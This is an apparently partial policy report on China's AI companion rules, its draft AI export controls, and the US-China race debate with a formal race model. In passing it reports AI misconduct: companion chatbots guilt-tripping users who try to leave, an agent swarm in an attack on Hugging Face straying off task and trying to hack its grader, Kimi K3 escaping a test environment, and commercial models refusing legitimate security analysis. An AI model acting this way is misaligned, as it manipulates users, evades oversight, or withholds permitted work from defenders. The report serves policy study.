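|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction, with no exemptions | Sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions for work, education and similar uses |
| Suicide risk | A human employee takes over the conversation | The provider steps in and offers help |
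| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives, and parental consent under 14 for other companion services |
| Older users | No imitation of the user's relatives | Guidance and warnings about risks |
| Training on chats | Separate consent for any chat data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Fines | No new fines | Up to 200,000 yuan |

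The change on training data probably matters most to the companies. Chinese standards had let them train on conversations by default as long as users could opt out, and the draft would have made them ask first. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) predicted that the CAC would soften or remove this provision because almost all the companies train on conversations. Providers still have to filter out health information and other sensitive details that users share, or ask for consent to use them.

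The CAC also dropped the human takeover. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. The CAC made the rules on children stricter, removing a draft provision that would have let parents approve a virtual partner for a 15-year-old.

### How companies and users reacted

Tencent removed custom characters from Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July ByteDance told Doubao's users that their custom characters would go offline on 15 July. The next day Alibaba announced that Qwen would disable humanlike and user-made characters on 10 July, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). The game company NetEase closed its companion app Miaoshi, according to IBTimes UK's *He Really Is Like My Family, Like My Lover*.

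The rules did not require these closures, because adults may still have companions. NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, called the decision a way to stop spending on a product with high risks and low returns. Someone who chats for five hours a day on a free app costs a lot to serve and pays nothing. Keeping the feature would also have meant checking ages and watching for distress in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. ByteDance mostly moved the business rather than giving it up, sending its users to Maoxiang, a separate companion app that charges for advanced features. MiniMax's companion app Xingye also stayed open.

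Doubao's users had created more than 8 million characters by 2024. A 19-year-old student told NDTV Profit that she and her virtual boyfriend had exchanged 280,000 messages in a little over a year, and that she had cried every day since the announcement. In Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a postgraduate credits her companion with pulling her out of self-doubt. Another woman, who had modelled hers on a former boyfriend and uploaded recordings of his voice, said the chats became an addiction and made her cling to the past. She moved her data to Maoxiang and paid for a copy on another platform, but neither felt the same.

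Other companion apps reported an influx of users from Doubao and Qwen and began asking for identification, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026). Rzeczpospolita's *Koniec z miłością do chatbota* describes a doctoral student, interviewed by the Spanish newspaper El País, who evades China's internet controls to talk to her virtual boyfriend through a private connection to Claude.

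Ordinary chatbots were probably the easiest substitute for companion chatbots. Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao still offer emotional support in normal conversation, according to Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* (2026). People can also become dependent on a chatbot without giving it a custom character. A 27-year-old office worker in China Daily's *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026) says she felt anxious whenever she couldn't reach her chatbot and returned to counselling.

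Age checks have been weak. Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the company "may" verify a user's age, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships*, and a child can register with an adult's phone or identity number. In Maoxiang's minor mode, though, the only characters available are a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a tutor in classical Chinese.

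### How good is the evidence of harm?

Chinese officials and journalists often cite a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center. Over 60 percent had used AI, and more than 20 percent said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Three weeks before the draft rules came out, CCTV reported that the survey covered seven provinces and that over 60 percent of the children thought AI had made them more interested in learning.

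The survey recorded what children thought of themselves at one moment, so it can't show whether AI drew them away from their friends or whether lonely children turned to AI. It was also about generative AI in general, so it is weak evidence about companion apps.

Surveys of young adults have similar problems. The Tencent Research Institute found that more than 70 percent of young internet users had felt dependent on AI at some point and that about 23 percent relied on it regularly. But in what appears to be the same survey, 98 percent of respondents were willing to try AI companionship, so the sample probably overrepresented enthusiasts.

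There is better evidence that companion apps try to stop people leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps, with OpenAI's GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o exchanged four pairs of messages with each companion and then said goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 goodbyes, the companion used a manipulative tactic, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that it had something more to reveal.

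In later controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased people's activity after they said goodbye, such as the number of messages they sent, by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to want to quit the app.

A companion may behave differently after two years than after four exchanges, and a longer conversation isn't the same as dependence. The fourteenfold figure is also relative to a low baseline, since people normally do little after saying goodbye. None of the six apps tested was on the Chinese market, but one, Talkie, is the international version of MiniMax's Xingye.

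The study supports the Chinese ban on obstructing people who want to leave. It offers no support for the two-hour reminder, for which the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A college student told Global Times that the pop-ups keep her from losing track of time. De Freitas found in earlier work that companions can relieve loneliness, so shutting them down takes that relief away from people who may have few alternatives.

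### Earlier Chinese rules and California's law

China has regulated consumer AI roughly one type of product at a time. Since March 2022, apps with recommendation algorithms have had to let users turn off personalised feeds and have been barred from using people's habits to charge them unfair prices, according to the law firm Han Kun. Rules on synthetic media, such as cloned voices, followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI services in August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. In the spring of 2026, regulators added rules on ethics reviews, standards for humanoid robots and draft rules on virtual humans, according to Han Kun.

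The CAC tends to write broad duties and leave the details to a standards committee called TC260. The 2023 rules required companies to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and TC260 explained several months later how to test for illegal content. By February 2026 the committee had asked for proposals for a standard on companion chatbots, which could define emotional interaction. Some of the companion rules resemble earlier rules for other products. China already limits the time minors spend on video games and requires a minor mode on phones.

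California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, in October 2025, about two months before the Chinese draft. Both require companies to disclose that a chatbot isn't human and to respond to signs of suicide risk. California requires break reminders every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. California also lets people who suffer harm sue the company, while Chinese regulators assess services in advance and can shut them down.

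Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, compared the Chinese draft with the laws in California and New York. She describes the American approach as letting people decide what relationship they want with AI, with legal intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach assumes that users are vulnerable and tries to build social values into the product.

### Protection or control?

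China may have written the rules because mass use of chatbots made its regulators deal with dependence early. Singer and Sheehan regard the draft as a significant move beyond content control towards wider harms. Early concern about dependence would also fit the duties that reduce engagement, such as letting people leave. But California acted first, and an American case often came up in Chinese policy discussions, in which a mother sued Character.ai after her son's suicide. Singer and Sheehan found no comparably publicised case in China. Mass use may explain why the rules cover adults as well as children, but it probably isn't the only reason they exist.

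The first prohibition in the rules adds little to existing censorship, though others may see the rules mainly as a way to extend it. The prohibition covers content that endangers national security, incites the overthrow of the socialist system or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of its past that it rejects. The list became longer between the draft and the final version, but companies already had to block most such content under the 2023 rules.

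The rules on monitoring users are more worrying. Providers must know who their users are, watch for distress and dependence, and sometimes alert a relative, even though many people confide in a companion chatbot because they don't want to tell their families. Providers may not share conversations with third parties without consent unless the law requires it.

The aim of protecting users still explains more of what is new in these rules. Any rule that makes companies intervene in a crisis requires some monitoring, and OpenAI also says it may alert parents and, in rare cases, the police. The rules could protect people more precisely, though. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, two Chinese legal scholars, argue that the rules identify vulnerable people too crudely and should also consider their mental condition. A depressed 30-year-old currently gets much the same protection as any other adult until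 a crisis begins.

The rules do little about the most serious risks from frontier models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They require assessments of popular companions rather than of dangerous abilities, so a model that could attack a power grid would fall outside them if it did not simulate a personality. They also apply only to services, so someone who downloads Qwen's weights and runs a companion at home has no provider to send reminders or call a relative.

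The rules may indirectly reduce flattery by AI models. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which can teach a model to agree with its users. The ban on "excessively catering" to users gives Chinese companies a legal reason to correct this. A less flattering model would also be more useful to an engineer whose plan is wrong.

Regulators could also add tests for dangerous abilities to the assessments and app-store checks they already use. Companies probably would not respond as quickly as ByteDance and Alibaba did when they withdrew their companions within two weeks of telling users. Those were free features that cost money to run, and a flagship model would be much harder to give up.

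## China's draft controls on exporting AI models

In October 2026 Beijing proposed controlling AI exports through its Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which it has kept since 2001. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. They can export any other technology once they register the contract, according to Global Times' *China updates tech export control catalogue*. In recent years the government has mostly used the catalogue for rare earths, magnets and battery materials, industries where other countries depend on China.

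### TikTok's algorithm and the sale of Manus

In 2020 the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold its US business to an American company. Beijing responded by adding algorithms to its export-control catalogue, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The new entry covered software that recommends content by analysing people's behaviour. ByteDance could still sell TikTok's American brand and user accounts, but it needed a licence to include the algorithm. Few buyers would want the app without it, so Beijing could in effect veto the sale. When a group led by American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, ByteDance licensed the algorithm to the new company rather than selling it.

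Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, had already moved from China to Singapore when Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry examined the deal, and a security review led by the National Development and Reform Commission then caused the companies to reverse it, according to ChinaTalk (2026). Beijing had to rely on its powers over investment because the catalogue didn't clearly cover a company that had moved abroad and then changed owners.

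### A draft list and a duty already in force

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48, which contains a draft addition to the catalogue and a registration requirement that took effect the same day.

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export controls, 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a Beijing law firm, counts six AI technologies that could not be exported and 17 that would need a licence. The proposed bans cover software that writes malicious code and keeps altering it to escape detection, if it is powerful enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents for such systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The licensed technologies would include the core of the largest models,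 tools that search for security flaws, some chip designs, and software that makes more than 10,000 AI chips work together.

Public comments closed on 15 November, but the ministries had published no final list by early December. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal. The commerce ministry moved faster on some walking robots, issuing final controls on 30 November that take effect on 29 December, according to 联合早报. Exporters will need a licence for robots above certain limits of weight, speed and range, and for software that collects data and trains models to control them.

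The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register with the commerce ministry before it sells any of the 40 technologies abroad, licenses one for use abroad, or passes control of one to a foreign owner. The duty also applies to exports that were under way on 16 October. The exporter has to disclose the technology, the parties, the destination, the end use and the value, though registration isn't a licence, according to The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall*. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a duty, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

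A change of foreign ownership counts as an export even if no code crosses a border, so a deal like Meta's would now have to be registered. If the draft becomes final, ChinaTalk expects such a deal to need an export licence too, and moving to Singapore would no longer free a start-up from Beijing's controls.

The duty hasn't stopped Chinese labs from publishing models. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

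### Three tests for a controlled model

The draft would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a leading model. This includes its weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for training it efficiently or running it faster. The draft covers a model if it meets any of three tests.

One test is whether training took at least 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same figure, and so does California's AI safety law. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. Epoch AI, cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that the largest Chinese training runs took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold.

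Another test is whether the model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 passes, with 2.8 trillion. Epoch AI had counted only three other Chinese models that met this threshold by 20 October: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. K3.1 Pro followed a few days later.

A mixture-of-experts model can pass on size and fall far short on computation, because only some of its parameters are active for each token. The name of one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active at a time. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. If Alibaba trained the model on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), the calculation would be:

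6 × 95 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

With all 2.4 trillion parameters active, the same training would take about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. With the design it chose, Alibaba would need to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 200 trillion that Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance cited as a guess for the American frontier labs. The computation test would therefore have missed every Chinese model released by October, so the controls depend mainly on the size test.

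A lab could avoid the size test by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters, but most seem to be building larger models. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

The remaining test is whether the model ranks among the world's top ten when the company exports it. The draft doesn't name a ranking. It accepts rankings of overall performance, specialised abilities, volume of use, safety or training efficiency from any mainstream testing organisation or large industrial platform, Chinese or foreign. Kimi K3 probably met this test when it came out, since it beat strong American models on several benchmarks. But the test could also cover much weaker models. The Xiaomi model that ranked third on OpenRouter in a week of October might qualify through its volume of use alone. A developer could even need a licence because its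 model was among the ten safest, which the ministries presumably did not intend.

The draft controls would also cover some models because of their training data. China would ban exports of models trained on "core data", its most sensitive legal category, and require a licence for those trained on "important data", such as information that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked. The Straits Times describes the size and ranking tests as applying only to models trained on important data, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat the data rule as separate. On their reading, the size test would apply to Moonshot's Kimi even if it wasn't trained on important data.

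### What companies could still do abroad

Whether a company needs a licence would depend on how its model reaches foreigners. The table applies the ministry's explanations to a model that passes one of the three tests.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an app, a website or an API | No licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
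| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Sells unpublished weights to a foreign company | Ordinary licence |

The ministry considers whether the technology itself leaves China, so the controls would not cover a person in Brazil using a Chinese chatbot, who receives answers but no weights. They also exclude technology that is already public, so nobody would need Beijing's permission to pass on a copy of Kimi K3. A lab would need a licence only when it first publishes a model. In its published answers to questions, the ministry says the automatic licence for open releases would let an export go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports it.

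This arrangement suits ByteDance, whose language models are mostly closed. It also suits Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max, at least while Alibaba serves foreign customers from its own cloud. It would be more of a burden for a start-up that wants to license an unpublished model to an American cloud company. The start-up could take the model outside the controls by publishing the weights first, but it would lose the licence fee.

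Jincheng Tongda & Neal points out that companies can't rely on the promised automatic licence until the final catalogue and its procedures appear. In ChinaTalk's view, this uncertainty gives labs a reason to publish large models soon, since weights that are already public will stay outside the controls.

### Why Beijing wants the controls

The commerce ministry gives misuse as its main reason for the draft controls. Malicious-code tools could help criminals or other hostile groups attack power grids, military systems or government networks. The ministry also says that it wants to keep AI under human control, and that the revision is routine and isn't aimed at any country.

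ChinaTalk divides the controls into those that protect intellectual property and those that protect state security. It puts the rules on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters mainly in the first group, and those on training data, hacking tools and software that translates minority languages in the second. But Xi Jinping connected the two aims in a 2020 speech, when he said that protecting intellectual property "weighs on national security".

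The Indian Express article emphasises China's bargaining power. Licences for chip designs of 14 nanometres and below, or for software that runs one training job across different makers' chips, cover technology that other countries may want and that helps China cope with American chip controls, but they do little to prevent misuse. Online services stay exempt, and their foreign users continue to depend on Chinese providers. The United States has used similar leverage. In June its Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from the company's most powerful models, and later lifted the restriction, according to KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026).

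None of these motives fits the whole draft. Selling a model's unpublished weights to one foreign company would need an ordinary licence, while releasing them to everybody would get an automatic one. A government that worried mostly about hackers or stolen designs would control open releases more tightly than single sales. The difference makes more sense if officials mainly fear another deal like the one for Manus, in which a foreign company buys a Chinese developer along with its staff and unpublished methods. Open releases bring users and goodwill to China, and the developer stays Chinese.

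Two months before the draft, Graham Webster, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing was undecided. Xi's July speech praising open source had not settled the matter, he wrote, because it also called for security and control. He doubted that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thought a cyber threat to China's own interests was more likely to trigger one, though officials had evidently not considered DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 too dangerous to publish.

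Thorbecke sees the draft more as a message. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, she writes that Beijing isn't stopping the outflow of models but "is making clear that it can". She also thinks a real cut-off could hurt foreign start-ups and research institutions even more than the Chinese industry. Her view is compatible with Webster's, because a licence that is automatic today lets Beijing put off deciding whether to restrict exports while reminding foreigners that it could.

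Beijing can restrict only future models, because it can't recall the Qwen and Kimi weights that people have already downloaded. If it cut off new releases, foreign users would have months to find a replacement, perhaps an American open model, while their current models slowly became outdated.

### Would controlling open weights make AI safer?

Neither Beijing nor the labs can recall weights that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore argues that export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. The Chinese draft has a possible chokepoint in the right place, just before publication, but the licence is automatic, so it would not block a release.

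Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This doesn't show how much the model helped the hackers, or whether they could have used another one.

Outside tests give a better idea of how capable the models are. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its 2025 tests the lag had been six to ten months. It also estimated that a 100-million-token attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports these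 figures and notes their limits. AISI had only a handful of simulated networks, and the estimates use advertised prices and leave out an attacker's other costs. Still, the seventyfold difference between DeepSeek and Claude is too large for those limits to explain entirely.

AISI also examined Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Webster writes that the two governments rated the offensive cyber abilities of recent top Chinese models as significantly behind. K3 did break out of one of AISI's test environments, but it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

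Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, but this lowered the model's score on a hacking test only from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The removal therefore eliminated about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still published a model far better at hacking than its last one.

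Removing data has a limited effect, probably because breaking into a computer takes much the same skill as programming one, and Moonshot wants its model to be good at programming. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that the method balances cost and effectiveness well but isn't perfect. It does more to stop amateurs, who will use a model as they find it, than to stop organised groups with their own engineers.

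Tencent also reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model, and Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3 in August. Ding and Anderson connect such changes to the proposed export ban, but the draft is unlikely to be the only cause. Z.ai acted two months before the draft appeared, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro a week after it, too soon to have changed the training data in response. The companies may have known about the proposal in advance, since the ministry says it consulted the main ones before publishing the draft. They also had commercial reasons to avoid being blamed for an attack.

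There is also a serious safety argument against controlling weights. In July an AI agent broke into systems at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An internal OpenAI research model, not an open-weight one, carried out most of the attack. Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attack, but the commercial models it tried refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the work with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the evidence private. The incident shows that defenders sometimes need a model they control, though one case can't show how often closed models refuse legitimate security work.

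Commey calculates how long attackers and defenders are delayed when a lab keeps an AI model private. Each group can build a substitute, steal or distill the private model, or wait for a foreign release. If a group finds a substitute at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's starting example, skilled attackers have a rate of 0.95 and an average wait of about 1.05 years. Defenders, such as small companies and the volunteers who maintain free software, have a rate of 0.70 and an average wait of about 1.43 years. After one year, 39 percent of the attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it at the start would help the defenders more.

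This leaves out opportunists, who would never find a substitute on their own and gain almost everything from publication. Commey adds them, along with the benefits of open access and the harm of being unable to withdraw a model. He then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% |
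| Give selected defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model private | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

Commey chose the ranges of the assumptions rather than measuring them, so the percentages aren't probabilities. Keeping the model private wins 32.3 percent of the time with wider ranges and 7.7 percent with narrower ones. The results are more useful for showing what the answer depends on. Keeping the model private does best when there are many opportunists and skilled attackers are slow to find substitutes.

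Chinese labs affect both conditions. Their open releases are among the main substitutes for closed American models, so attackers and defenders everywhere get comparable models sooner. If Beijing stopped these releases, an American lab's decision to withhold a model would delay attackers for longer. More defenders would also be in the position of Hugging Face's security team, but without GLM to use.

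As a compromise, Beijing could delay the automatic licence to give defenders early access. How well this works depends on how fast defenders can use the model to fix their systems. With Commey's starting figures, they take about five months on average, and a six-month head start would give a typical defender about a 60 percent chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute or the weights come out. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after the model became available online. Even if only defenders had been able to use it in those 11 days, a typical defender's chance of finishing in time would have been about 7 percent.

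Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to delay the release of model weights by six months. This wouldn't give defenders a head start over attackers, because companies would sell access to the models through the cloud in the meantime, and some customers may be attackers. To give defenders a useful head start, Beijing would have to choose which of them got the weights early. If it chose mostly Chinese defenders, foreign organisations would get the weights on the same day as their attackers.

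## The argument that the United States cannot slow down because of China

Beijing's draft export controls would do little to slow Chinese labs. American opponents of AI regulation often cite those labs' progress as the reason the United States can't slow down either. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks American labs should slow down anyway, but only by an amount that depends on China.

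### Amodei's proposal

Amodei set out his plan on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to continue training models but improve them slowly enough for safety work to keep up, which he calls pacing. Two developments persuaded him. Since about the summer, AI has advanced much faster because models increasingly help to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. In the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

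He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes that even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has committed itself to this already.
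2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because coordination between competitors can be legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asks for a halt to sales of advanced chips to China and a crackdown on chip smuggling and unauthorised distillation. He had already told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that it was "absolutely correct" that China would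 jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but most measurements put China less than a year behind. Under his rule, democracies acting alone could gain only part of that time unless they first widened their lead. Anthropic made the case for widening it in a paper on AI leadership in 2028, published earlier in 2026. According to The Decoder, the paper's favourable scenario has the United States 12 to 24 months ahead if Washington closes the loopholes in its chip and distillation policies.

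### Support from rivals, refusal from Trump

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at his company in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Altman sees two main risks: people losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power through it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the slowdown, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed.

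President Trump rejected it the next day, during a trip to Ireland. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He accepted that there could be guardrails but didn't describe any. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that he called the companies' fears a hoax in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a company frightened by its own models could slow down without anyone's permission. He suspected Amodei of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors.

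According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI with technological barriers and preserve American dominance. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this interpretation, but the plan does ask Beijing to cooperate on safety while Washington tries to widen its lead. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder what China would get in return.

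Other critics question the idea of an AI race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it means to lead. One country may have the best model while the other has better drones or more factories using AI. He also finds it odd that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it would obey the Chinese government.

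Technology companies have also benefited from the race story. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Mark Zuckerberg warned the US Senate that restrictions on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat a performance that justifies an unpopular building programme. This benefit explains why companies repeat the story, but it doesn't show whether China would overtake a slower United States.

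In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and is winning the race it proposes to slow. AI Impacts asks why Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei, who all warn of huge risks, don't agree among themselves to pause and then approach China's leader. Competition law partly explains this, but it would not stop them from asking for a pause.

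### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman studied this kind of bind more than a decade earlier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, where the winner may also cause a disaster that ruins everybody. Their model has five quantities:

- Capability (c) is how fast a team could go if it took no precautions. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ.
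- Safety (s) runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. If the winner's safety is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.
- The maximum capability (μ) shows how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If it is small, a weak team can win by cutting precautions.
- Enmity (e) is how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.
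- The number of teams is n.

A team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety, s, and the team with the highest score wins. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is the level of enmity between teams.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know these values, and enmity is 1. If the stronger team chose complete safety, its score would be −0.2, and the weaker team could beat it with a safety level just under 0.7. The stronger team therefore lowers its safety level to 0.3, where its rival has nothing to gain by cutting precautions further. The stronger team scores 0.5, which the weaker team could match only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The stronger team wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

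If enmity is 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. The weaker team would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to match that score, so winning would be worth 0.3 to it. Losing is also worth 0.3, half of the stronger team's safety level, so the weaker team has no reason to try. The chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. In general, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

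Amodei's rule is the special case in which enmity is 1, so the leader can give up exactly as much speed as its lead. With less enmity, the leader can give up more.

The table shows the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
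|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More rivals and more enmity raise the risk in every column of the table. The risk is also higher when teams know about capabilities than when they know nothing, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But when enmity is low, two teams are safer if they know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own.

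Later work has qualified the result that races are more dangerous when teams' capabilities are public knowledge than when they are private. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that this holds only in highly decisive races, where a small lead greatly improves a team's chance of winning. In other races, the benefit of discovering that a rival is far behind outweighs the danger of discovering that it is close.

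*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a possible disaster doesn't deter racing if the winner's advantage is big enough, because coming second offers no protection from the disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing serves a country's interests. Supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. The paper argues that racing makes the rival more likely to race, and that the benefits may be smaller than people think.

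Sharing the prize would reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every company to donate part of any enormous profit from AI. If two companies with an enmity of 1 pledged half of that profit to causes they both fully valued, their enmity would in effect fall to 0.5, and the risk in the table would fall from 67 to 42 percent. Companies could sign such a contract, but it is harder to imagine governments agreeing to share a military advantage.

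### How well the model fits the United States and China

The model assumes that a disaster would harm every competitor, which fits the dangers that worry Amodei. A swarm of agents that took over the internet would harm both countries, no matter which one built it. High enmity between the competitors also fits his view, since he writes that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and could let China dominate democracies militarily.

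The idea of two teams fits less well, because the closest competitors at the frontier are both American. Alberto describes frontier progress as dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. In the model, the winner's safety depends on the gap between first and second place, so fear of China can't be what stops one American company from slowing down when another is right behind it.

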